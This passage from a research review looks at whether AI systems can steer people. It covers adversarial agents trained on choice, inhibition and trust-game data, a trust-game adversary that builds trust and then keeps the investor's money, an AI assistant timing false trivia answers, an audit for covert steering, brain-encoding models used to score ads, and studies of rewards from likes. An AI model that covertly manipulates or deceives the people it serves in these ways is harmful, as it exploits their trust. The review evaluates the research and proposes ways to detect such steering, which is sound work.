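| 6 | No | Yes | Target | Sad face |

Two quick rewards lead the player to prefer the target square. On trial 3 the player will probably stay with it, so the adversary can use up a reward on the other square without the player finding it. The sad face makes the player more likely to switch, so the adversary leaves the other square empty on trial 4. Players who try that square and get nothing tend to go straight back to the target, so on trial 5 the adversary can safely use up another of that square's rewards.

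Each square carried three rewards. The player tried the target five times and found all three of its rewards, but tried the other square only once and found none. Preferring the target is a sensible response to that evidence. The adversary's influence in this task therefore came largely from controlling what players could find out, and it did not require them to be irrational.

This kind of steering depends on having the right model of the person. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against simulated Q-learners, and it got them to choose the target square 73.4% of the time using different tactics, such as saving most of the other square's rewards for the end of the game. When they swapped the two adversaries, the one trained on human data got only 55.2% from the Q-learners, and the one trained on Q-learners got 58.1% from the model of human players. Dan and Loewenstein, who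 devised the task, had found the same dependence in simulations with reward schedules fixed in advance (*From choice architecture to choice engineering*, 2019). A schedule optimised for the correct model of the learner produced 64% target choices, while one optimised for a wrong model produced 53%, slightly worse than the 55% from a schedule based on common sense.

A trained network may not be necessary, however. Dan and Loewenstein's task became an international competition in which 3,521 people each played against one of the submitted schedules or programs. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem won with a rule they wrote by hand, which they describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025). The rule rewarded every second click on the target at first, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the player tried the other square, the pattern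 stopped and resumed only once the player had committed to the target again. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as they did against the trained adversary under the same limit of 25 rewards a side.

The two results come from separate experiments, so they aren't a direct comparison of the methods. Still, they suggest that the AI mainly added convenience, because it found an effective strategy from about 48,000 recorded choices without anyone having a theory of what attracts people. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues had a theory that people value regularity for its own sake, but they acknowledge that a feeling of control or a dislike of uncertainty could also explain their result. Neither team measured brain activity, so it is unknown how far the steering worked through reward prediction errors.

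### Causing errors and building trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method on a test of response inhibition and on a social exchange game. For the game, they trained two adversaries with different aims.

| Task | Adversary's aim | Limits on the adversary | People behind the learner model | New people | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice | Target square chosen | 25 rewards on each square | 484 | 157 | 70% target choices |
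| Response inhibition | More errors | Fixed number of each kind of image; no data on the player's responses | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with images in random order |
| Exchange, for profit | Highest earnings for itself | Five repayment levels, from 0 to 100% | 232 | 209 | Earned more than a partner repaying at random |
| Exchange, for fairness | Equal earnings | Same five levels | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with the random or profit-seeking partner |

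In the response-inhibition task, people saw 350 images and had to press the space bar for common "go" images but hold back for rare "no-go" ones, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary, which controlled only the order of the images, spread the no-go images through the session but put more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. Among people who made fewer than 32 errors, this led to about two extra errors per person. The result shows that the method can exploit lapses of attention, but it is not evidence about reward because the adversary set no rewards in this task.

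The exchange game is closer to commerce. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could give some or all of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount given, and the adversary decided what share to return. In earlier data, people invested more after a generous repayment, so the profit-seeking adversary had to balance returning enough to earn trust against keeping more for itself.

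The profit-seeking adversary began with high repayments, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it sometimes gave back as much as 75% to draw them in. Dezfouli and colleagues show the resulting earnings only in a graph, but the adversary earned more than both the random partner and the fair one, and both differences were statistically significant.

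The adversary trained for fairness was also generous early on, to raise investments enough that it could equalize earnings. If the investor hands over 10 units, they become 30, and returning about a third leaves each side with 20. If the investor hands over fewer than 5, no repayment can make the earnings equal. The researchers changed only what the adversary scored points for, and the same procedure produced a partner that shared.

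In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), groups of four people drew on a shared pool, and any units they returned to it grew by 40%. The researchers trained recurrent networks to imitate players, then trained an AI to divide the pool in a way that maximised these virtual players' total earnings. In the main experiment, 640 new people played 40 rounds under either the AI or one of three simple rules. Groups under the AI earned about 150% more than those under the best simple rule, and the earnings were split more equally. The AI often cut off players who returned little, but only briefly, whereas a rule that allocated units strictly in proportion to what people had returned tended to exclude such players permanently.

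In this experiment, the virtual players behaved almost exactly like the real ones, even with an AI that no one in the training data had encountered. This supports the imitation step more strongly than the choice task does. The method can also work through something other than reward. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) used a learned model of trust to time an AI assistant's false answers in a trivia game, which lowered the scores of student teams.

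### An audit for covert steering

If a system can use rewards to steer people without their ever noticing, an outside check would be valuable. In 2026, George, Iyer and colleagues proposed one in *Attractor Inversion* that examines the learner model's internal state. They replaced the usual recurrent network with a "TinyRNN" of only four internal units, few enough to map how the state moves from trial to trial. The original learner models were also small, with ten units for the choice task and eight for response inhibition, according to the *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*.

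If the network repeatedly receives the same input, such as "chose this square, got nothing", its prediction eventually stops changing. The value it settles at is called a fixed point, and it is also an attractor if nearby states move towards it. George and colleagues express the fixed point in log-odds, where zero means that both choices are equally likely.

In the choice task, George and colleagues found that the fixed point for unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 without an adversary to +1.11 with one, equivalent to a rise in probability from about 44% to 75%. After a run of unrewarded choices, the modelled player normally leans slightly away from a square, but under the adversary continues to favour it. This fits the tactic in the six-trial example, where the target can go unrewarded without losing the player, who has learned to expect nothing better elsewhere. They conclude that the adversary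 reshapes the whole pattern of a person's decisions and does not just nudge them one trial at a time.

The analysis by George and colleagues appears to use existing data. Both of its tasks come from the study by Dezfouli and colleagues, whose records are public, and the abstract mentions no new participants. If so, the response inhibition result needs careful reading. The fixed point for no-go images moved from −2.81 to +1.32, yet people in the original experiment made only about two extra errors. A fixed point describes what would happen after an endless run of no-go images, but players saw them on a tenth of trials, so the fitted network can change a lot even when people's behavior changes little.

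The audit fits a TinyRNN to a user's behavioural log, extracts the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flags the user if that point falls outside the range found among people who aren't being steered. George and colleagues call this deployable, but the abstract gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. If the audit wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary users, checking a million of them would produce 10,000 false alarms. An auditor would also have to decide what counts as a reward in a real log, which is obvious when the screen shows a smiley face but much less so when someone watches half a video.

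George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point before any steering predicts how susceptible they will be, with a correlation of −0.60. They classify 36% of people as resistant, and these people were nearly indifferent between the options at the start. An operator could use this forecast to pick targets as easily as an auditor could use it to protect them. But different people played the ordinary and adversarial versions of each task in the original study, so its data alone could not show directly that a person's starting point predicts that same person's later response. Showing this would require an experiment in which each person plays both versions.

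### From two squares to a market

Players of the choice task had no reason to care which square they clicked. Shifting someone from indifference to a 70% preference is much easier than getting them to buy a car they don't want or abandon a political party. The stakes were also tiny. In the competition, players who faced the winning program and divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, while the others collected 24.6, so being steered cost the second group about three and a half cents. People might have explored the other square more if they had had more to lose.

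The adversary also controlled every reward in the game, which no advertiser does, and players had no rival offers. Each game ended after 100 choices or ten rounds. Nobody checked whether players still favoured the target after the program stopped placing rewards, so these experiments provide no evidence of a lasting shift in preference.

Other differences favour the real operator. The experiment required 25 rewards on each side to make the problem hard, but a shop does not have to subsidise its competitor's products as generously as its own. A platform may also hold years of records on each user, whereas the adversary began each game knowing nothing about the player. The 70% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a company could achieve. A more realistic experiment would give people their own money to spend, add a second seller whose offers the system does not control,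 and check weeks later what they buy.

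## Brain scans and models that predict brain responses

The steering experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues did not show whether reward circuits were responsible, but brain scans come closer to showing this. Most of the relevant studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. The signal lags that activity by several seconds and combines the activity of many thousands of neurons. It can show that the ventral striatum became more active, but it does not measure dopamine.

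### Personalised videos in the scanner

The most direct way to test whether a feed engages reward regions is to scan people while they watch their own feed. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior*, did this with 25 students at Zhejiang University who used TikTok. Just before each scan, the researchers signed in to the student's account and recorded six minutes of the clips that the app suggested. The control clips were the same 29 for every student and came from a new account with no viewing history. In the scanner, the students watched alternating one-minute blocks of the two kinds of clips, with half-minute breaks between blocks.

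Nine in ten students preferred their personalised clips. Those clips also produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps judge what things are worth, and in part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals. But watching the videos did not activate the ventral striatum or the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain with many dopamine neurons.

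Experiments on mice in the same paper make this harder to interpret. The mice repeatedly pressed a lever to have the equivalent prefrontal and thalamic regions stimulated, and the stimulation activated their dopamine neurons. So the regions that responded to TikTok are connected to the dopamine system, at least in mice, but the human scans detected no response in that system. Yang and colleagues point out that the students only watched. They could not swipe, which is the part of using a feed that most resembles pressing a lever.

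An earlier TikTok experiment did find a response in the midbrain. Su and colleagues, whose work Wadsley and Ihssen (2023) cover in *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies*, scanned 30 users watching either personalised or general videos. The personalised videos produced more activity in the ventral tegmental area, which is part of the midbrain, and in parts of the default mode network, a set of regions active when people daydream or think about themselves. Some researchers worked on both experiments, so a difference in outlook is unlikely to explain the conflicting results. The ventral tegmental area is tiny and hard to image, and with 25 or 30 people a real effect can easily show up in one sample and not in the next.

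Neither comparison isolates the algorithm's effect. Personalised clips differ from general ones in subject and familiarity, and people like them more. A friend who knows someone's taste well might choose clips that produce the same scans. To test whether algorithmic personalisation does anything beyond giving people what they like, researchers would need a third set of clips that viewers enjoy as much as the personalised ones but that no algorithm picked.

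The evidence on likes is easier to interpret because the experimenters controlled the reward. In *The Power of the Like in Adolescence* (2016), Lauren Sherman and colleagues showed 32 teenagers photos in a mock-up of Instagram, including some the teenagers had submitted, and chose how many likes each photo appeared to have. The teenagers' nucleus accumbens was more active when they saw their own photos with many likes than with few. This supports the idea that social approval works as a reward. However, the experiment didn't involve a recommender system, and approval from classmates offline might well have the same effect.

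Studies of heavy users are even weaker evidence of how feeds affect people. Wadsley and Ihssen found 28 MRI studies of social networking, 13 of them on compulsive or problematic use. In some, problematic users had a smaller ventral striatum, or one that responded more strongly to images related to social media. The best of the studies on brain structure used an app to track 62 people's Facebook use for five weeks and found that heavier users had a smaller nucleus accumbens. Other studies did not find this, though most of them relied on people's own estimates of their use. Almost all the studies on structure took a single measurement, so they cannot show whether social media changes the brain or an existing brain difference makes some people use it more. Wadsley and Ihssen call it premature to conclude that problematic use is a disease process like drug addiction.

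### Why activity does not identify a feeling

Even a clear response in the ventral striatum would not prove that someone was enjoying a video. Inferring a mental state from brain activity is called reverse inference, and how well it works depends on what else activates the region. Suppose a region becomes active in 80% of rewarding moments and in 40% of moments that are merely surprising. If half the moments in an experiment are rewarding and the rest are merely surprising, seeing activity raises the probability that a moment was rewarding from 50% to 67%. If only a fifth are rewarding, the probability rises from 20% to 33%, so the moment was still more likely to be merely surprising. Wanting something and receiving it can both raise activity in the ventral striatum, so a scan may not separate the two parts of reward that matter most here.

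A recent experiment shows how easy it is to read too much into a brain scan. *Short-video viewing temporarily shuts down cognitive control networks, study finds* (Setionago, 2026) describes how Tiantian Hong and colleagues had 56 young adults watch short videos, which they could skip by pressing a button. The researchers counted a video as liked if the person watched it to the end and as disliked if they skipped it before halfway. During liked videos, activity fell below its resting level in two brain regions that help people monitor and control what they are doing.

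This sounds like the "autopilot mode" that the European Commission described in its case against TikTok. But Hong and colleagues warn against reading it as a failure of self-control, according to ThePrint, because passively watching a video gives the brain little conflict to deal with. Their data support this warning, since activity in one of the two regions, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, was also below its resting level during disliked videos, which people skipped without difficulty.

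### Forecasting a market from thirty people

Brain activity that predicts sales may be enough for a seller, even if it doesn't show what viewers feel. Neuroforecasting uses brain activity in a small group to forecast how a large population will behave. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people while they considered 36 documentary films seeking money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. For each film, participants saw a picture for two seconds and a description for six, then chose whether to contribute. They had $5 to spend, and the researchers carried out one of their decisions, picked at random. At the time of the scans, nobody knew which films would reach their funding targets. Weeks later, 18 of the 36 had done so.

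Activity in the nucleus accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex helped to predict what each participant would choose, but only activity in the nucleus accumbens helped to forecast what happened on Kickstarter. The researchers repeated the experiment with 32 new people and 36 other films. The table shows how often statistical models predicted correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

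| What the model predicts | Using what participants said or chose | Using activity in selected brain regions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A participant's own choice | 86.4% | 57.8% |
| Funding on Kickstarter, first experiment | 52.9% | 59.1% |
| Funding on Kickstarter, second experiment | 55.8% | 61.1% |

Asking a person what they will do predicts their behavior far better than scanning their brain. Scans had an advantage only in predicting the behavior of the market. Genevsky and colleagues explain this by the order of the stages in a person's decision. An early emotional reaction, which involves the nucleus accumbens, may be similar from person to person, while the later weighing of pros and cons brings in considerations that differ between people.

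The advantage is small, though, at about two films in 36 in the first experiment. A model that used the whole brain reached 67% accuracy, but a simple rule based on the pictures advertising the films could have done better. Films advertised with a picture of a face were funded 83% of the time, against 50% for pictures of text and 17% for pictures of places. With 12 films of each kind, someone who predicted success for every face and failure for every place, and tossed a coin for text, would have been right about 72% of the time. That figure is inflated because the rule comes from the same films it is tested on, and the link with the nucleus accumbens held up when the researchers took the type of picture into account. Still, anyone selling brain scans as a forecasting service should have to beat rules like this one.

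Lester Tong and colleagues got a similar result for online video in a study of 36 people, reported by Stanford News (2020). Brain activity and behaviour in the scanner both helped to forecast how long other people would watch a video online, but only brain activity helped to forecast the video's popularity. The useful signal was more activity in the nucleus accumbens and less in the anterior insula, a region associated with unpleasant arousal, at the start of the video. According to PsyPost, later work by Genevsky found that forecasts from the nucleus accumbens held even when the people in the laboratory differed demographically from the market.

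*The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* (Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to ordinary shopping. The researchers showed 22 hungry customers photos of 78 dishes from a restaurant chain's new menu and compared their brain activity with the chain's sales over the following year. Activity in the right ventral striatum correlated with sales at r = 0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in sales between dishes. The researchers tried three ways of choosing where in the ventral striatum to measure, and the correlation they highlight is for the spot that responded most to dishes these same participants liked.

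Researchers have also studied brain responses to political persuasion. *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness* examines propaganda videos made by the Islamic State. It used the similarity of viewers' responses in reward regions, and in regions used to think about other minds, to predict how persuasive people would rate the videos. A high rating does not show that a video changed anyone's beliefs, much less that it would lead someone to join a terrorist group.

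Scanners are expensive and do not fit in a shop, so some researchers use electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG detects changes within milliseconds, but it mostly picks up activity in the outer layers of the brain and cannot directly measure the ventral striatum. In *Predicting entrepreneur fundraising success from focus group EEG data*, Yun, Heaton and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 28 people as they watched 14 pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank*. They used the balance of activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain, which researchers commonly take as a sign of wanting to approach something.

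This balance in the first few seconds of a pitch correlated at almost 0.6 with how much 497 people online said they would like to invest. Averaged over a whole pitch, it also correlated with the money the entrepreneur obtained (r = 0.66). It did not predict whether the entrepreneur got a deal. The similarity between viewers' brain activity did predict this, but only around 47 to 50 seconds into the pitch.

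Such results call for caution because Yun and colleagues checked 59 overlapping stretches of each pitch, and about three would pass the usual test of significance by chance alone. The researchers calculated that, with only 14 pitches, they had a 38% chance of detecting even a large effect of viewers' similarity. They describe the study as exploratory.

### From forecasting to influence

A seller can use brain activity to forecast which of several products or advertisements will do well, but an accurate forecast doesn't show that the activity caused anyone to buy. The films in Genevsky's study might have drawn both accumbens activity and money because they were good. If someone edited a bad film to excite the accumbens, for instance by adding a shot of a chocolate cake, the activity might rise without increasing donations.

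Weak forecasts could still help a sponsor choose between versions of an ad. If the correlation of 0.28 from the restaurant study also held for 20 cuts of a commercial, choosing the cut with the highest response in the ventral striatum would produce sales about half a standard deviation above the average cut. Choosing the actual best seller would produce sales about 1.9 standard deviations above it. The extra revenue depends on how much sales vary between cuts, which may be very little for edits of one commercial, even though sales of dishes on a menu can vary enormously.

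Scanning a new group of people for every commercial would still be slow and expensive. A brain-encoding model would make this unnecessary, since it predicts the response from the video itself. Nobody's brain has to be recorded when the model is used, which matters for laws on neural data.

### How TRIBE predicts a brain response

In March 2026 Meta released TRIBE v2, the best-known brain-encoding model for video. Marketers have since built tools on it that score advertisements before any customer sees them, although its licence permits only non-commercial use.

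1. Three existing AI models turn the video into numbers. One handles the images, one the soundtrack and one the words that people speak.
2. The system lines up the three streams in time.
3. A transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, combines them with a code for the person whose brain it is predicting.
4. For each second of video, the system gives a predicted fMRI response at 20,484 points on the surface of the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

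Training adjusts the model until its predictions resemble real scans of people watching and listening to the same material. Meta used more than 500 hours of scans from more than 700 people. Averaging the predictions over the codes for individual people gives the predicted response of a typical viewer.

The surface map leaves out deep regions such as the ventral striatum. A marketing tool that converted this map into a "reward" or "dopamine" score would have to infer that score from activity in cortical areas such as the medial prefrontal region. In Genevsky's experiments, activity in that region predicted individual choices but did not forecast the market.

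TRIBE's predictions are useful for some purposes, but a tool that uses them to rank two edits of the same advertisement may be ranking the model's errors rather than real differences. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) used TRIBE v2 to repeat an earlier scanning experiment that compared two styles of data visualisation. In the part of the experiment on colour, the model got the direction of the difference right in seven of nine cortical regions. Random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The predicted differences were also small. The largest was 0.087, while the model's responses to an ordinary video ranged from about −0.35 to 0.54. Two edits of the same advertisement would presumably differ by even less than two styles of chart.

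### A test on 48 YouTube videos

The ad-scoring tools depend on an untested link between predicted brain activity and what viewers do. In July, Sahu and Pandey (2026) checked this link in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps*, using YouTube's "most replayed" graph, which shows how often viewers return to each moment of a video. They say their model is the version of TRIBE that won a brain-prediction competition in 2025, but the training data they describe match those of v2, so it may be very close to the model marketers use.

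They ran the first minute of 48 videos through TRIBE, from music and comedy to science. For each second t, they reduced the thousands of predicted responses to a single number,

eₜ = √( (1/V) Σ Pₜᵥ² )

where Pₜᵥ is the predicted response at point v on the cortex and V is the number of points. A high eₜ means that the video is predicted to drive the cortex strongly at that moment, whatever the direction of the response.

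Comparing this curve directly with the replay graph would be misleading. People often replay the start of a video, and predicted brain responses also tend to be strongest there, so the curve and the graph would correlate even if TRIBE could not predict which moments appeal to people. Sahu and Pandey therefore fitted a smooth trend over time to each series, subtracted it and correlated what was left. They did the same with two very simple signals, loudness and the amount of motion on screen.

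TRIBE's average correlation with replaying was 0.058, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation for loudness was 0.040. Restricting the prediction to particular networks of the cortex didn't help, and neither did looking at the medial prefrontal cortex (0.088). The replay graphs were consistent enough for a good predictor to score up to about 0.9. The results make a correlation above roughly 0.14 unlikely, but 48 videos are too few to exclude a small one.

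Sahu and Pandey used TRIBE's full output to train a second model to predict replays. On videos it had not seen, the correlation was 0.47, but a model that ignored the brain predictions and guessed the average replay curve of the other videos also reached 0.47. Under a stricter correction for timing, the brain-based model fell to 0.14, and its predictions matched the replay graph of an unrelated video as well as that of the right one. This result should most worry buyers of ad-scoring tools, because a company that skipped these checks could honestly believe that its product worked.

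To find where the information was lost, Sahu and Pandey applied the same test to the three streams that enter TRIBE. The image stream contained a faint signal about which moments people replay, while the sound and word streams contained none. That faint signal was absent from the brain activity TRIBE predicted from the streams, so someone trying to identify replayed moments would have done slightly better using the image stream directly.

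Sahu and Pandey think this happens because the model learns the average response of many people, which removes the variation that matters for behaviour. Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, since Genevsky and colleagues also averaged over 30 people and still forecast the market a little. TRIBE's map also leaves out the nucleus accumbens, which seems at least as likely a cause. The two tests also differ in that Genevsky and colleagues compared whole films, while Sahu and Pandey compared moments within a video. Sahu and Pandey also tried to rank whole videos by views and likes and failed, but every video in their sample was already popular.

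Replaying is also an odd measure of what a sponsor wants. People replay a moment because it was funny, or because they missed a detail, such as the amount of flour in a recipe. The result counts against using TRIBE to find the gripping parts of a video, and it gives marketers no reason to expect TRIBE to predict sales any better. The study didn't measure sales.

### Making an image for a chosen brain region

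Direct targeting involves both predicting a brain response and creating something that produces it. *NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) creates videos for this purpose with a procedure modelled on evolution. The system starts with 20 text prompts, each put together from a menu of attributes such as subject, lighting and camera movement. An AI model turns each prompt into an image, and a brain-encoding model predicts how strongly the image would activate a chosen brain region. The best 30% of prompts become parents of the next generation, which mixes their attributes and adds some random changes. After 400 trials, the system animates the best image and spends another 200 trials improving the movement in the two-second clip.

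NEvo produced videos of faces for a region that responds to faces, and videos with strong, coherent movement for a region that responds to motion. It recovered these preferences without anyone describing them to it. But the same brain-encoding model guided the search and scored the results, and no person watched the videos in a scanner. Any search that tries hundreds of options tends to find some that score well because of the model's errors. NEvo also works only on visual regions, so it shows how someone might search for a rewarding advertisement, but it did not search for one.

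*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) went further by testing its images on people. It converts an existing image into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the image's content. A brain-encoding model predicts the brain's response from the embedding. The system repeatedly adjusts the numbers to raise the predicted response in the target region, and an image generator then draws a picture from the result. A second brain-encoding model, which plays no part in the adjustments, checks whether the picture itself should have the intended effect.

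The researchers chose to target the amygdala, a deep brain region involved in emotion, in their scanner experiment. They averaged brain-encoding models of eight people who had each viewed thousands of photos in an earlier project, so that the images might also work on other people. They picked 65 photos with a predicted response close to zero and used NeuroVolve to make two new versions of each, one to raise activity in the amygdala and one to lower it. They also searched 72,000 existing photos for the 65 with the highest predicted response and the 65 with the lowest. Six new people then saw all 325 images twice.

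| Comparison of measured activity in the amygdala | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Images made to raise it, against neutral photos | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Images made to lower it, against neutral photos | Lower, but not significantly (p = 0.09) |
| Images made to raise it, against images made to lower it | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Images made to raise it, against the highest-ranked photos | No significant difference (p = 0.87) |
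| Images made to lower it, against the lowest-ranked photos | No significant difference (p = 0.74) |

This is good evidence that an AI system can design images that raise activity in a chosen deep brain region, even in people whose brains it has never modelled. It is little evidence of how many people would respond this way, because there were only six participants and the statistical analysis averaged over them, with the images as the sample. The generated images also did no better than existing photos, so a sponsor with a large picture library could have used the brain-encoding model to pick images from it instead of generating new ones.

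The images made to excite the amygdala mostly show faces with strong expressions, including wide smiles with visible teeth, and those made to quieten it show buildings and vehicles. Advertisers have long known that smiling faces appeal to people. Chen and colleagues also show that targeting one region can change activity in others. Their generated images produced more activity than the highest-ranked photos in the orbitofrontal cortex, which many neuroscientists associate with the value of rewards. They suggest that the slightly unnatural pictures were harder to recognise, which would be another case where activity in a "reward region" has an explanation other than reward.

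### What direct targeting would still need

Neither NEvo nor the NeuroVolve experiment targeted the ventral striatum. NeuroVolve's success with the amygdala suggests that a region's depth in the brain need not be an obstacle if the training scans cover it well. But the amygdala responds to things visible in a picture, such as an expressive face, whereas the ventral striatum's response to a picture of a sandwich depends on whether the viewer is hungry, what they expected to see and what the sandwich costs, none of which the picture shows. A brain-encoding model whose only input is the video would miss these factors. It would need information about the individual viewer, which an operator may hold. Researchers can also use such information to fit models of reward learning from behaviour alone.

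Advertisers usually show an advertisement many times. If the response in the ventral striatum partly reflects a reward prediction error, an advertisement designed to produce a large response on the first viewing may produce a much smaller one by the tenth.

Researchers would then have to test whether raising the response increases sales. In a convincing experiment, they would make several advertisements for one product, with the same price and information, and optimise one of them for predicted activity in the ventral striatum. They would scan new people to confirm that this advertisement has the intended effect, then show the advertisements at random to thousands of shoppers and count purchases. The most important comparison is with an advertisement chosen by ordinary testing, in which the seller runs several versions and keeps the one that sells best. Ordinary testing measures sales directly,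 whereas a predicted brain response may not match the real one, and the real one may not lead to a purchase.

Direct targeting is therefore most likely to be commercially useful before a campaign starts, when there are no clicks or sales to learn from. A studio choosing between trailers, or a party choosing between slogans it doesn't want to test in public, might pay for even a slightly better guess. Once an advertisement is running on a large platform, sales data arrive within hours, and a predicted brain response would be useful only if it added information to them.

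## Platform data and field experiments on feeds

Brain scans show that likes can activate reward regions, but not that likes change what people do next. Platform records can help show whether they do, because they contain both the reward, such as the number of likes on a post, and the user's later behaviour.

### Posting for likes

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed just over a million posts by 4,168 people. About half of them used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. The researchers adapted a model of how fast a rat presses a lever for food. Pressing quickly takes effort, but pressing slowly delays the next meal. When food is plentiful, a slow rat misses more of it, so it should press faster.

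In the adapted model, a post replaces the lever press and likes replace the food. In a simple version, a user who leaves τ days between posts bears a cost of

C/τ + Rτ

where C reflects how much effort posting takes and R is the average rate at which likes have been arriving. The first term is the effort of posting in quick succession, and the second is the likes missed by waiting. The total is smallest when τ = √(C/R). If C is 4 and R is 1, the best gap is two days. If likes arrive four times as fast, the best gap is one day. Users don't have to calculate any of this, because the model adjusts R and the gap after each post, in proportion to the reward prediction error.

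This model described about 70% of Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a constant average rate. When a user's estimated R was high, the gap before the next post was about 18% shorter than when it was low, a difference of roughly eight hours. On the three forums, the gap was 8 to 18% shorter.

These records could have other explanations. A football fan may post more and get more likes during a World Cup without the likes causing the extra posts. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes on a mock platform for 25 minutes. The researchers invented the likes, giving each post 0 to 9 in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

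Likes can therefore change how often people post, at least for a few minutes. An operator decides how many people see a post, which gives it some control over likes. It could probably get someone to post more by showing their posts to more people. The effect may be weaker for influencers, since people with more Instagram followers responded less to likes in the experiment.

Lindström and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural results cannot identify the brain process involved. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (Niazi, 2026), a review of research on social status and the brain, rates the direct imaging evidence on online status-seeking as limited or extrapolated from other settings.

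### Learning and habit

Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, tried to separate learning from habit, such as posting every morning because one always has. They studied 2,696 Twitter users who had taken an online happiness survey and volunteered their account names. They developed their analysis on 1,138 of these users, registered it publicly, and then repeated it on the other 1,558.

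They compared seven models of how long a user waits before posting again.

| Model | What determines the expected gap |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed | A constant average for each user |
| Changing | An average that drifts over time |
| Habit | The user's own recent gaps |
| Reward learning | Recent likes |
| Reward learning with two rates | Recent likes, with good and bad surprises counting differently |
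| Habit and reward learning | Recent gaps and recent likes |
| Habit and reward learning with two rates | Recent gaps and recent likes, with good and bad surprises counting differently |

The last two models combine two predictions:

expected gap = w × (gap predicted from habit) + (1 − w) × (gap predicted from likes)

The habit weight w differs from person to person. Suppose someone usually posts every two days, but a run of popular posts would shorten the gap to one day if they learned only from reward. Their expected gap is 1.7 days with w = 0.7 and 1.2 days with w = 0.2.

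The combined models fitted best in both samples, and also better than the model from Lindström and colleagues. The version with two rates fitted better in the first sample and the simpler version in the second, so there is little evidence that people learn differently from good and bad surprises. Users also tended to post sooner after a post that got more likes than expected. Turner and colleagues simulated users from the fixed, changing and habit models, but none of these models reproduced that pattern. The effect was small, and this check was not part of the registered plan.

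The most frequent posters had higher habit weights. Turner and colleagues suggest that changing the interface may influence habitual users more than changing the rewards. Younger people and women had lower habit weights, so their posting depended more on likes. But age accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in habit weight, and the gender difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. An operator would therefore learn almost nothing from age or gender about which users respond most to likes. Habit weight had no detectable relationship with wellbeing.

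The model treats all posts as the same action, so it can help explain how often people post, but not whether they learn from likes what to post about. The second question would matter more to a political campaign or a brand.

Both studies also concern posting, which differs from scrolling. Writing a post takes effort and the likes come later, whereas a swipe takes almost no effort and brings the next clip immediately. Turner and colleagues suggest that researchers could extend their model to scrolling. Xu and colleagues analysed viewing records, but their results don't establish what keeps people watching.

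### Feeds and slot machines

Feeds resemble slot machines in that good clips turn up unpredictably, but no public evidence shows that any operator calibrates a variable-ratio schedule to keep people scrolling.

The Chinese short-video platform that Luo and colleagues studied illustrates the difference. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, and the user watches about 120 of them, or three in ten, for five seconds or more. The user can't tell whether the next video will hold their attention, so the experience resembles a variable-ratio schedule. But the system scores the candidate videos and sends the 10 to 20 with the highest scores. The procedure that Luo and colleagues describe doesn't include holding back a good video to make the next one more exciting.

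*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports that an Indian platform similar to TikTok deliberately makes its feeds irregular, mixing a few random posts into each one to learn more about what its users like.

The comparison also assumes a ratio schedule, on which rewards depend on the number of responses. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after a period of time, however often the animal responds during it. Swiping through clips resembles a ratio schedule, but checking for likes is closer to an interval schedule, because likes accumulate whether or not the user looks. Turner and colleagues assumed a ratio schedule for posting but say this is unlikely to hold exactly. Lindström and colleagues' main prediction, that people post faster when likes are plentiful, holds under both schedules, so evidence that people learn from likes is not evidence that platforms use a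 variable-ratio schedule.

Researchers have not established that unpredictability is what keeps people scrolling. Ge, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use*, note that existing research often cannot separate its effect from those of novelty, clip quality and the algorithm's adaptation to the user. They treat the role of unpredictability as a hypothesis to test. Peng, Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond physical isolation*, warn against treating general brain studies of uncertain rewards as direct evidence about smartphones.

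Researchers could directly test whether unpredictability keeps people watching with a fairly simple experiment. They could show two groups the same 30 good clips and 70 dull ones, spacing the good clips evenly for one group and randomly for the other, and measure how long each group watched. If both groups watched for equally long, unpredictability would probably not be what keeps people watching.

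The evidence so far supports only the claim that feeds deliver rewards unpredictably and that people adjust at least their posting to the rewards they get. A recommender trained to lengthen sessions might learn to space out good clips without anyone intending it. Detecting this would require internal logs showing that the system repeatedly passed over clips it predicted the user would enjoy more.

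### Turning personalisation off

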